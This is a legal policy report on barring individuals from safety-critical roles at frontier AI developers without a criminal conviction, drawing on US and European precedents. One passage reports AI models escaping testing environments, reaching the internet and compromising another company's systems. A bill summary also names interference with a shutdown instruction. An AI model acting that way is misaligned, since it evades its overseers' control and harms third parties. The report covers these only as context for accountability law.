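# Barring individuals from safety-critical roles in AI development without a criminal conviction

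## What a non-criminal bar is and where AI law stands

Regulators, courts and professional bodies in many countries can bar a named person from a position of authority without first proving a crime. In September 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil fraud suit against Elon Musk over his posts about taking the carmaker Tesla private, and asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. They settled two days later. Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years and paid a $20 million penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations. No prosecutor charged him with a crime. The settlement let him stay on as Tesla's chief executive and run his other companies. He later founded xAI, which trains some of the most capable AI models.

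A bar is an order or rule that forbids a named person to hold a kind of role, temporarily or permanently. Musk's bar was very narrow, covering one post at one company for three years. The SEC had first asked for a bar covering every listed company in the United States. Because Musk agreed to the terms, his bar was also an undertaking, a binding promise to stay out of a role, made in place of a contested order.

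A dismissal can look like a bar from the outside, but an employer dismisses people for its own reasons and only from its own staff. An executive fired by one AI company can take charge of training at a competitor within days. A fine takes money but leaves the person's authority unchanged. If a regulator revokes a company's licence, everyone there stops work, including the many who did nothing wrong, while the person whose decision caused the trouble can look for the same job at another licensed company. Some bans apply to the person but require a criminal conviction, so they need proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually have to wait for a trial.

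### Protection and punishment

A bar can serve two aims, which quickly diverge when it is applied to a real person. Suppose the head of releases at an AI company approves a launch without reading an evaluation that showed the model could help someone build a weapon. Colleagues notice in time, and nobody is hurt.

If a bar is meant to protect the public, the main question is whether the person would repeat her misconduct. The bar should last as long as the risk does, so if she can show after a year that she has changed how she works, there is no longer a reason to keep her out. Blame matters little, because a protective bar could apply to someone who has done nothing wrong, such as an auditor who inherits a large shareholding in the company he audits.

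If a bar is meant to punish the executive, it should reflect what she deserves. A three-year bar should then last three years even if she reforms in the first month, and a person without fault should not be barred at all. Deterrence does not fit neatly under either punishment or protection, because a bar that frightens other executives into reading their evaluations protects the public regardless of what this executive would do next.

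The answers to most of the hard questions about bars (how much proof, what sort of hearing, how long) depend on whether the aim is protection or punishment. Regulators have a reason to call every bar protective, because punishment tends to bring stricter procedural requirements. The barred person loses a career and much of their reputation under either label.

### The roles a bar might cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers set different thresholds for which models count. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training.

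Most people who work at such a company have no power to cause a disaster by themselves. A safety-critical role is a position whose holder can start, approve, stop or conceal high-risk AI work, or who certifies that it is safe. Six positions seem to fit:

- The chief executive sets the budget and the deadlines for safety work, and can overrule anyone who asks for a delay.
- Board members responsible for safety receive the warnings that staff and auditors send upward, and can force a repair or let the warning lie.
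- The person who approves a training run or a release is often the last one able to halt it.
- A holder of access to the model weights (the numbers that training produces, and which amount to the model itself) can leak or sell a copy that nobody can call back.
- The safety officer who signs evaluations can hold up a dangerous model by refusing to sign, or hide the danger by signing a test that was never properly run.
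- The outside auditor can catch what insiders have missed or buried, or can give customers and regulators false confidence in controls that do not work.

Job titles are a poor guide here, since one person may hold several of these powers and someone with a modest title may have access to the model weights.

The approval of tests also belongs on the list, alongside training and release. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's models got out of evaluation environments that belonged to third parties, and Meta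 traced its incident to a mistake in how it had configured a test. In all of these cases the trouble began during testing, so a bar that covered only the person who approves a public release would have been irrelevant. (Neither account names an individual at fault.)

### Enacted AI laws

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider can be a natural person, so someone who built and marketed a model alone could be fined personally. The Act does not extend that fine to a company's officers or give the Commission power to remove them. For other AI systems, member states set much of the detail on penalties, including non-monetary measures, so any of the 27 national laws could include a bar even though the Act does not.

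Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report a serious incident, and breaking its published framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws penalize the developer, and neither creates a procedure for removing an individual from a post. Illinois also has a frontier law, but its penalty clauses still need to be checked for a way to bar individuals.

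California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, and empower an internal team to check that those controls work. It must also bring in an independent external auditor or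 evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

None of the four commitments carries a penalty. The accord still matters for the design of a bar, because a company that keeps its promises will have an identifiable safety committee and auditor. A regulator who later wanted to bar someone for failing in one of those roles would at least know who had held it. The signatories also acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

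### Bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after certain incidents, including a loss of control over the model, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills ten or more people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill lists it as in committee.

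A company that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $2 million for each day of violation, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the section on emergency orders. Every penalty falls on the "covered entity", and the culpability that the Secretary must weigh when setting the amount is also the entity's. Individuals appear in the bill mainly as witnesses whom the Secretary could subpoena to testify.

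The least specific clause in the Kill Switch bill would let the Secretary refer an actual or expected violation to the Attorney General, who could sue for "appropriate relief". The clause does not limit that relief to money or specify a defendant, so a government lawyer might ask a court to keep a particular executive away from the shutdown controls. The bill would give that request little support, because it imposes duties only on companies and does not mention barring a person.

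Two other bills also regulate organisations. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, a provider that refused would get a seven-day warning and could then pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The government could not block the release. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify developers' safety measures, and would require officials to revoke the licence of any that submitted a misleading plan or lost its independence from the industry. Because the organisation holds the licence, revoking it would not in itself stop an auditor who signed a bad report from joining another organisation. AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory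 organisation (SRO), modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. An SRO is an industry body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only bill here that plainly threatens individuals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the prohibitions or try to get around them, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter.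 Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that individuals outside any company and certain company decisionmakers could go to prison if they violate the law recklessly. The bill is in committee, and the Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts mention any power, short of imprisonment, to bar a person from a role. This is weaker evidence than the bill's text would be, because a one-page summary leaves most things out. An agency with the power to authorise developers might well set conditions on who runs them.

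If the published accounts are complete, though, the bill leaves a wide gap. A release manager would face no personal penalty for carelessness that fell short of recklessness, or for recklessness that a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt. Dissolving the company would not help much in either case, because its experienced staff would look for work at the remaining developers.

### How large the gap is

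In October 2026, Giorgos Tsetis, an entrepreneur who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, wrote in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) that nothing yet holds the people at the top of AI companies personally legally accountable. This is roughly right if he means AI safety statutes. The EU, California and New York laws contain no bar on company officers, and the one proposal that clearly reaches executives is a criminal bill with poor prospects. But the claim is too broad if he means the law as a whole. Tsetis himself notes that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible, and the SEC took a chairmanship away from Musk without needing an AI statute.

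Tsetis also argues that companies treat financial penalties as "just another line item". How far this is true depends heavily on the size of the company. Under the Kill Switch bill's fine of $20 million a day, a developer that only just qualified, with $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. A developer with $50 billion would need almost seven years of continuous defiance to do the same. The argument for reaching individuals is therefore strongest at the largest developers, where the daily fine is smallest relative to revenue.

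He leaves open whether personal accountability should be civil or criminal. The conduct he has in mind includes releasing a system despite known serious risks, hiding problems from regulators, ignoring a safety team's warnings and underfunding that team. A prosecutor could probably bring a criminal case over hiding problems from a regulator. Underfunding a safety team would be much harder to prosecute, but it bears directly on whether the same executive should be in charge of the next training run.

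## Why the law can bar a person without a conviction

Courts in the United States and Europe have let governments remove people from responsible positions without convicting them of a crime, and their reasoning would probably cover barring people from running frontier AI development. But courts have also rejected bars that singled out a political group, had no connection to a person's fitness for the work, or shut people out of too much private employment, and a hurried AI statute could have any of these flaws.

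### Licensing and fitness

In 1882 West Virginia passed a law requiring doctors to have a certificate from the State Board of Health. A physician named Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876 and held a diploma from a medical college in Cincinnati. The board decided that the college was not "reputable" and refused him a certificate. The state then prosecuted him for practising without one, and a court fined him $50.

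The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The justices agreed that people have a right to follow a lawful occupation and that a state cannot arbitrarily take away an established practice. But a state may set conditions that protect the public from ignorance, incapacity and fraud, if they suit the occupation and people can meet them with reasonable study. Dent's practice had been lawful until 1882. He lost the right to continue because he had not shown that he was qualified, and he had not taken the board's examination.

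The Court also accepted that a state could impose further conditions on practising doctors as medical knowledge advanced. Nobody currently needs a licence to approve a large AI training run, so a new requirement would apply mostly to people already doing that work, as West Virginia's applied to Dent.

The conditions must still be relevant to the job. In 1953, Rudolph Schware applied to take New Mexico's bar exam, and the examiners refused him for lack of good moral character, citing false names he had used in the 1930s, several arrests, and his membership in the Communist Party until 1940. He had used the false names partly to get work from employers who discriminated against Jews. No court had ever tried him, and the examiners called no witnesses at his hearing.

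In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that any qualification for practising law "must have a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity" to practise. Requiring good character met that test, but the Court ruled for Schware because the examiners had no reasonable basis for finding that he lacked good character. The Court said that an arrest shows only that someone probably suspected the person of an offence.

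An AI regulator could fail in either way. A rule that the person who signs safety evaluations must report the results honestly is obviously connected to the job. But if the regulator barred a safety officer only because another agency had opened an investigation into her, it would be relying on the equivalent of Schware's arrests. Blanket rules based on status are also risky. In *In re Griffiths*, a committee had excluded a woman from legal practice solely because she was a resident foreigner, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her because nobody had questioned her character or fitness. If a state barred foreign residents from every job with access to model weights, it would face the same objection, though Congress might have more room to do so on national security grounds.

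### When a bar counts as punishment

The Constitution's double jeopardy clause stops the government from trying a person twice for the same offence. If a bar were a criminal punishment, a regulator who imposed one could prevent a later prosecution. The barred person could also demand the other protections of a criminal trial, including a jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The leading case concerned John Hudson, the chairman and controlling shareholder of two very small banks in western Oklahoma. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, concluded that Hudson and two colleagues had arranged loans for him in other people's names. He needed the money to recover bank stock he had pledged against loans in default. The regulator alleged that the scheme had cost the banks almost $900,000 and contributed to their failure. In October 1989 the three men settled,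 agreeing to pay a total of $44,000 and to take no part in the affairs of any bank without written permission from regulators.

Nearly three years later, federal prosecutors indicted all three over the same loans. The men replied that the government had already punished them.

They had a decent argument at the time, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that a civil penalty far out of proportion to the government's loss could be a second punishment. That case concerned Irwin Halper, who had overcharged the Medicare health programme by $9 on each of 65 claims. He went to prison and then faced a civil penalty of $130,000.

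In *Hudson v. United States* (1997) the Court abandoned that approach as unworkable. All civil penalties deter people to some extent, so treating deterrence as punishment would threaten nearly all of them. The Court returned to an older two-step test. The judge first asks whether the legislature intended the measure to be civil. Congress had never called the banking bar "civil", but it had given agencies the power to impose it, and the justices took this as evidence of civil intent. The judge then weighs seven factors to decide whether the measure is so punitive in purpose or effect that it is criminal anyway. Only "the clearest proof" will override the legislature's intent to make a measure civil.

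The table applies the factors to a bar on leading frontier AI work.

| Factor | The banking bars in *Hudson* | A bar on leading frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restrain the person? | Only mildly, since losing a career in banking is nothing like prison | Similar if she can still work elsewhere in technology |
| Has history treated it as punishment? | No, because it resembles withdrawing a privilege that the state granted | Less clear, because AI developers hold no such privilege today |
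| Does it apply only to people with a guilty state of mind? | No, because continuing disregard for a bank's safety is enough | Depends on the drafting |
| Does it serve retribution or deterrence? | It deters, but civil measures may do that | Same |
| Is the conduct already a crime? | Yes, but this was not enough to make the bar criminal | Sometimes |
| Does it have another purpose? | Yes, a stable banking industry | Yes, preventing disasters |
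| Is it excessive for that purpose? | The Court did not discuss this separately | A lifetime bar for one careless signature might be |

Two of these rows would cause problems for someone drafting an AI bill. One is the history of treating bars as the withdrawal of a privilege. An AI executive's authority comes from her employer, so a regulator would have no licence to revoke. The lack of a licence would not make a bar unlawful. In *Schware* the Court declined to decide whether practising law was a right or a privilege, because a state needed a valid reason to exclude someone in either case. But the AI regulator could not use one of the arguments for treating the banking bars as civil. Congress could make that argument available by requiring government approval for people in safety-critical roles and letting the regulator withdraw that approval.

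The other is the state of mind the law requires. A legislator might want to spare executives who made honest mistakes, and so allow a bar only for recklessness or intent. Under the third factor, that limit makes the bar look more like punishment. No single factor decides the question, so a recklessness requirement alone probably would not make the bar a punishment. The banking law avoids this problem by covering both "willful" disregard for a bank's safety and disregard that is merely "continuing". An AI statute could do the same, for example by covering an executive who repeatedly leaves safety reports unread, whatever her motive.

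All nine justices agreed that the prosecution of Hudson and his colleagues could go ahead, but only five joined the main opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the case was easy on the narrower ground that the offences were different, because the regulator had to prove loans above a legal limit and the prosecutors did not. He also warned that governments could use their many civil sanctions to punish the same person repeatedly. Justice David Souter suspected that proof clear enough to make a civil penalty criminal might become more common. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to drop the "clearest proof" requirement. The result in *Hudson* therefore looks more secure than its heavy presumption in favour of the government, a difference that would matter if Congress wrote an unusually harsh AI bar.

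The bankers in this case accepted their bars by agreement, but the settlements preserved the power of other federal officials to take further action. An AI release manager who signed a similar undertaking after an accident could still be prosecuted over the same release. Her lawyers would warn her of this, so regulators may find it harder to get quick settlements.

### Bars that name people or groups

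Archie Brown had worked on the San Francisco docks for more than 25 years and was an open Communist. His union local elected him to its executive board three years running, starting in 1959. That year, Congress made it a crime for anyone who had belonged to the Communist Party within the past five years to serve as a union officer. A jury convicted Brown, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors never claimed that he had proposed a political strike or anything illegal.

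The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Brown* (1965). The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The government argued that the law was not a punishment because Congress wanted only to prevent future strikes. The justices answered that imprisonment is still punishment even though it is also partly meant to prevent future harm.

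A protective purpose helped the government in *Hudson* but not in *Brown* because the cases differed in who decided that the person was dangerous. A banking regulator brought allegations against Hudson individually, and he could have contested them. Congress had already decided that every Communist might start a political strike, so nobody examined whether Brown was likely to. Under *Brown*, a legislature may describe the conduct or characteristics that disqualify people, but a court or agency has to decide who fits the description.

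Congress therefore could not pass a law barring a named AI chief executive, however badly he had behaved. It probably could not bar "everyone who ran a testing team at OpenAI in July 2026" either, because the Court has treated a description of a closed group like a list of names. A ban on members of a group that campaigns for faster AI development, or for a halt to it, would resemble even more closely the law under which Brown was convicted.

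General rules about a person's position are much less likely to be struck down. The justices contrasted Brown's case with a banking law that barred people in the business of selling new securities from also serving as bank officers. Anyone holding both jobs might be tempted to steer the bank's customers towards their own firm's securities, so the law did not condemn any particular group. A rule barring people from certifying the safety of an AI company in which they own shares would work the same way.

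A harder case is a rule that removes a chief executive if one of her company's models causes a disaster. The rule would apply to whoever held the job and give everyone advance notice, which should be enough to satisfy *Brown*. It could still be unfair to an executive who had done everything right.

### Research, publication and code

If a regulator bars a research director from approving training runs, she can still publish a paper explaining why she thinks the regulator was wrong. But a bar on "AI research" may prevent her from publishing it, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech then becomes a serious obstacle to the bar.

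There is a reasonable case for a bar that covers writing, because much of the work of running an AI project is writing code, instructions to staff, and comments on training plans. If the bar exempted writing, a barred executive could keep directing the project without the title. Lawyers also work mainly with words, and states still license them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Konigsberg v. State Bar*, California required its lawyers to have good moral character and excluded people who advocated the violent overthrow of the government.

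The case against the wider bar is stronger, at least for publication. A ban on publishing stops speech before anyone knows what it will contain. It would cover former insiders who know how an AI company's safety work failed, so the public would lose their evidence along with any dangerous technical details. Preventing someone from disclosing a method for building weapons is a different aim, better served by a rule about that information than by a rule about the person's career.

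Code falls somewhere between speech and conduct, because programmers read it as an explanation and computers carry it out as instructions. A sensible rule would depend on what the barred person is doing. Writing part of a frontier developer's training system is participation in the project, while posting a small program to illustrate an argument is much closer to publishing an article. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a barred engineer who publishes free software that a frontier developer then uses.

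Even a bar limited to holding office can violate free speech if it is based on a person's beliefs. Under a U.S. Supreme Court opinion in a case about admission to legal practice in Arizona, examiners could not probe an applicant's "views and beliefs" to build a case for excluding her. A federal appeals court had earlier found that the law used against Archie Brown violated the First Amendment, although the Supreme Court decided his case on other grounds. An AI regulator could ask an executive whether she hid a test result, but should not ask whether she thinks warnings about superintelligence are exaggerated.

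### Director disqualification in Britain

Britain is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing in civil and criminal cases, but it gives extra protections, including the presumption of innocence, to people facing a criminal charge. To decide whether a case is criminal, the court uses three tests, known as the Engel criteria: how domestic law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the nature and severity of the possible penalty.

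The court applied these tests to company directors in *DC, HS and AD v. the United Kingdom* (1999). Three directors of an insurance agency had approved loans that broke a rule against a company helping people buy its shares. An English judge found no dishonesty or attempt at personal gain, but held that the directors should have known the loans were unlawful. He barred them from running companies for three to five years. They complained to the Strasbourg court that they had not received the protections of a criminal trial.

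The Strasbourg judges rejected the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded". They said that English law classified disqualification as civil and that the matter was regulatory. Disqualification carried no fine or prison sentence, only a ban on acting as a director without a court's permission. The judges accepted that a great deal was at stake for the directors but did not think this made the case criminal. They reached this result even though the rule the directors had broken carried a possible prison sentence.

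The judges called the matter regulatory but gave little explanation. The ruling had large practical effects, because the directors could not claim the presumption of innocence or the specific defence rights of a criminal trial. The court also saw nothing unfair in the use of statements that one director had been legally compelled to give a liquidator. It noted that the directors had not contested those statements in the English case, and that both sides had agreed the facts by the time of the hearing. An AI executive who contested a bar based mainly on her own compelled interviews would have a better argument than the directors did.

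The directors also relied on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. The court held that any interference was justified because public confidence in limited companies matters to a modern economy and the bars were not disproportionately long. A government could make a similar argument about public safety and frontier AI.

Even in a civil case, the government must give the person a fair hearing within a reasonable time. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that disqualification proceedings against Eastaway, a director of the Blackspur companies, had taken too long. He then tried to use that ruling to escape an undertaking he had given not to act as a director. The English courts refused to set the undertaking aside, according to *Eastaway v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry (2007)*, a summary by the barristers at Maitland Chambers. A bar can therefore remain in force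 even when the government's delay has breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

### How much work a bar can close off

A bar on one kind of management job leaves a person many other ways to earn a living. Lithuania barred former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, from a much wider range of jobs, both public and private. The private-sector restrictions ran from 1999 to 2009, according to ITCILO's case summary, *Sidabras v Dziautas v Lithuania*. Another summary, *Sidabras and Dziautas v Lithuania*, lists lawyers, notaries, bank employees and teachers among the people affected.

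In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), two former KGB officers challenged a Lithuanian law that barred them from many private-sector jobs. The government argued that Article 8 gives nobody a right to keep a job or choose a profession. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the government, finding discrimination in the enjoyment of private life. According to EFHR (2010), the court reasoned that a far-reaching ban on private employment affects private life, and that the law had treated former KGB officers differently from everyone else on the basis of their loyalty to the state.

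The judges disagreed on how to reach that result. One wrote in a separate opinion that the ban was disproportionate and should have counted as a violation of Article 8 by itself. Thomassen (2004), in *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania*, dissented in part because she had difficulty treating restrictions on former KGB employees as discrimination. This matters for AI because a regulator that made an individual finding against a careless executive would not be discriminating against a group. The executive would therefore need the Article 8 argument to challenge a ban, and the majority did not decide the case on that ground alone.

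A barred person's chances of finding other work would depend heavily on how broad the bar was. Someone barred only from approving training runs at a handful of frontier developers could still join a software company, a university or a bank. But she might struggle to find any skilled office job if she were barred from working "with artificial intelligence", and that bar would cover more jobs each year as more employers adopted the technology.

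Winning in Strasbourg might not help her much either. The two men later brought a second case against Lithuania, and The Moscow Times (2015) reports that they lost because they could not prove that the KGB law had kept them from finding work. Another former officer, Rainys, won 6,000 euros in compensation.

### What a statute would need

A statute with the following features should survive in both the United States and Europe:

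- **A general rule.** The legislature describes the failing, such as certifying an evaluation that never took place, and leaves an agency or court to decide who is responsible on evidence about that person.
- **A civil purpose and a civil procedure.** The statute says that the bar exists to protect the public, and keeps large fines and prison terms in separate provisions. Money penalties did no harm to the government's case in *Hudson*, but the Strasbourg judges gave weight to the absence of a fine.
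- **A list of roles.** The statute names the safety-critical roles that a bar can close, and each bar goes no further than the person's failing justifies.
- **Room to speak.** The barred person may publish, teach, criticise the regulator and give evidence about her former employer.
- **A way to ask permission.** The Oklahoma bankers could seek written approval from regulators, and a court let one of the British insurance directors keep a directorship for twelve months on conditions. An AI regulator could use the same device to let a barred engineer return to research under supervision while keeping her away from release decisions.

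## Grounds for a bar: fault, unfitness, position and predicted danger

A legislature that bars people by a general rule has to choose the ground of the bar, meaning what must be true of a person for the rule to apply. Existing laws use four grounds: the person did something wrong (fault), she is unsuited to the role (unfitness), she held a certain office when the organisation failed (position), or she seems likely to do harm later (predicted danger).

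Suppose the head of releases who approved a launch without reading a crucial evaluation told the truth afterwards and had never skipped one before. She would probably keep her job if the law required fault, but she could easily lose it if her position alone were grounds for a bar.

### Fault: removing an American banker

John Hudson and the other Oklahoma bankers accepted their bars under a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e). The statute requires a regulator to show misconduct, a harmful effect and a culpable state of mind before removing a banker.

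Misconduct includes breaking a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator. It also includes taking part in an "unsafe or unsound practice" and breaching fiduciary duty, which is roughly the banker's duty to act in the bank's interests instead of her own.

The harmful effect is easier to show than the term suggests, because actual or probable damage to the bank is enough, as is personal gain for the banker. A near miss also counts, since the test covers cases where the interests of depositors "have been or could be prejudiced". If an AI statute used this wording but replaced depositors with the public, the unread evaluation would meet the test even though the launch harmed nobody.

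The state of mind is where the head of releases would escape. The misconduct must involve either personal dishonesty or the wilful or continuing disregard for a bank's safety that the Supreme Court weighed in *Hudson*. She did not lie, and one lapse is not continuing. Unless she knew what she was ignoring, it was probably not wilful either. If investigators found that she had approved her last six launches the same way, the regulator would have a good case. This is a sensible way to treat bankers, whose carelessness usually does its damage slowly. It makes less sense for a job in which the first mistake could be the disaster. (America's nuclear regulator has a rule that is stricter still about state of mind, and requires deliberate misconduct.)

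Under the same statute, the regulator can seek to remove a bank officer without meeting the three requirements above if she knows that someone at the bank has broken anti-money-laundering rules on reporting suspicious transactions. The regulator must consider whether she took appropriate action to stop the violation or prevent another. An AI statute could treat falsified safety tests the same way. The regulator could then seek to remove a board member who learned of a faked evaluation and did nothing, without having to show that she took part in faking it.

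Two other features would suit an industry whose staff change employers often. A regulator can rely on what the person did at another bank or another kind of business, according to a manual from the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. The regulator can also start removal proceedings after a criminal court has acquitted the person.

### Unfitness: two British tests

Section 6 of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* requires a court to disqualify a director for between two and 15 years if the company has become insolvent and the director's conduct in that role makes her "unfit to be concerned in the management of a company". Since a 2021 amendment, the section also covers directors of companies dissolved without becoming insolvent. No conviction is necessary, and a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Kangs Solicitors allows a bar for conduct that might also be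 a crime.

Insolvency only triggers an examination of the director. It can happen after she has left, and it proves nothing against her. The outcome therefore depends on whether she is "unfit", a term the section does not define. A schedule to the Act lists matters for the court to consider, including how far she was responsible for the company's breaches of the law, how often she misbehaved, and the harm she caused or could have caused.

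A person can be unfit without being dishonest. In *Re Sevenoaks Stationers* (1991), the Court of Appeal considered an accountant named Cruddas, who had been a director of several failed companies. The judges did not think him dishonest, but they found him unfit because he had been incompetent or negligent to a very marked degree. A British judge applying that approach to the head of releases would have to decide how bad it is to approve a powerful model without reading its safety results. It seems to me that this would be markedly negligent only if reading the results was plainly her job.

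Courts have also held that section 6 concerns past conduct. In *Re Grayan Building Services* (1995), the Court of Appeal decided that a director whose conduct fell short must be disqualified even if she has since reformed. This is in tension with the idea that the bar exists only to protect the public from future harm.

British financial regulators have a much looser test. Section 56 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) prohibit someone from working in regulated finance "if it appears to it" that she "is not a fit and proper person" to do so. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has a similar power. No company has to fail first, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone lost money or broke a rule. The order can cover one function or all of them, and the person can later apply to have it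 changed or cancelled. The FCA's guidance on fitness covers honesty, competence and financial soundness.

A regulator can lose on its main allegation and still have an argument for a bar, as the case of David Hobbs shows. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor decided that his conduct on a single day in August 2007 was market abuse. It proposed to fine him £175,000 and prohibit him from working in finance. According to *David John Hobbs v FCA*, a tribunal found that he had not engaged in market abuse, but it had to treat his fitness as a separate question.

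An AI regulator with a section 56 power could stop the head of releases from approving launches while letting her do other work. It would not need to wait for her employer to collapse, which matters because a developer can be both highly profitable and dangerous. The risk is that the regulator uses the "fit and proper" test to bar people for anything it dislikes. A legislature could reduce that risk by specifying what each role requires. Someone who signs evaluations would need honesty and enough technical knowledge to notice a badly run test. Someone with access to model weights would have to be reliable about security, but might not need management skill or a talent for evaluation.

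### Position: the American laboratory ban

American laboratories that test human samples need a federal certificate. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can revoke it for acts such as breaking the testing standards or refusing to let inspectors in, whether by an owner, an operator or "any employee". GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* bars anyone who owned or operated a laboratory that lost its certificate from owning or operating another for two years. The government does not have to prove that the owner knew what the employee was doing.

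Sol Teitelbaum became director of Physicians Independent Laboratory in California on July 21, 1999. Less than four weeks later, state inspectors began a survey and found the laboratory in breach of nine of the main federal conditions. He left the following July. In October 2000 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees laboratories, moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate and told him he would be barred too.

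Teitelbaum objected that he had been only an employee and that the faults dated from before he arrived. The Departmental Appeals Board rejected both arguments in *Sol Teitelbaum, M.D.* (2002). It held that an employed director could count as an operator. It also held that the ban had a sufficient basis even if every fault predated him, because he had not disputed that serious faults remained uncorrected while he was in charge.

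This is harsh but not absurd, because Teitelbaum had almost a year to fix the laboratory and provided no evidence when CMS invited him to explain why it should not hold him responsible. However, after a serious incident, an AI company may badly need an experienced outsider to take over its safety work, and she might reasonably refuse the job if such a rule could end her career over problems she inherited. A statute could give new arrivals a fixed period to fix the problems they find before the ground applies to them.

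A title alone does not make someone an operator under the laboratory ban. An operator oversees all facets of the laboratory and bears primary responsibility for reliable results. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Vitas Laboratory, LLC, DAB CR6135 (2022)*, Iowa inspectors had found no laboratory at a company's registered address in August 2017. The judge revoked the company's certificate and barred its owner, but not the man listed as laboratory director on its applications, because he had not been an operator. An AI law would need a similar definition based on real power, or companies could list a junior employee in place of the person in charge.

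The Vitas decision came five years after the inspectors' visit. A laboratory that asks for a hearing can generally keep its certificate until a judge rules, and the owner's ban starts only when the revocation takes effect. A position-based ground makes the case against the individual simple, but the case against the organisation can still take years.

Once in force, the ban also puts the person's next employer at risk, which gives laboratories a strong reason to check whom they hire. In HHS's *Friendship Family Planning Clinic of Indiana* (2019), the clinic lost its certificate because its laboratory director, Ulrich Klopfer, was already under a two-year ban.

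In 2012 Congress softened the law for cases where a laboratory receives samples as a test of its accuracy and sends them to another laboratory for analysis. The Secretary may now impose a lesser sanction in those cases instead of the ban on owners. An automatic ban can be far out of proportion when the owner is a hospital group with many laboratories and only one of them broke the rule. Automatically barring an AI company's chief executive would also be out of proportion if a small research team lost its authorisation over a paperwork failure.

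### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. She was first barred because of her position, then barred for fault, and finally convicted of a crime.

In March 2016, CMS (2016) wrote to the director of Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, and to Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, whom it addressed as owners, proposing sanctions. CMS did not need to prove that Holmes had lied to anyone. Inspectors had found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and the company had failed to correct them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFF Health News' *In Pact With Federal Health Officials, Theranos Says It Will Not Operate*.

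In July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate. Thielking (2016) reported that regulators had banned Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for at least two years. Theranos said the ban on owners and operators followed from the revocation "as dictated by the regulations". But according to BioPharma Dive, the penalties were not due to take effect until September, and an appeal would delay them until a judge upheld them.

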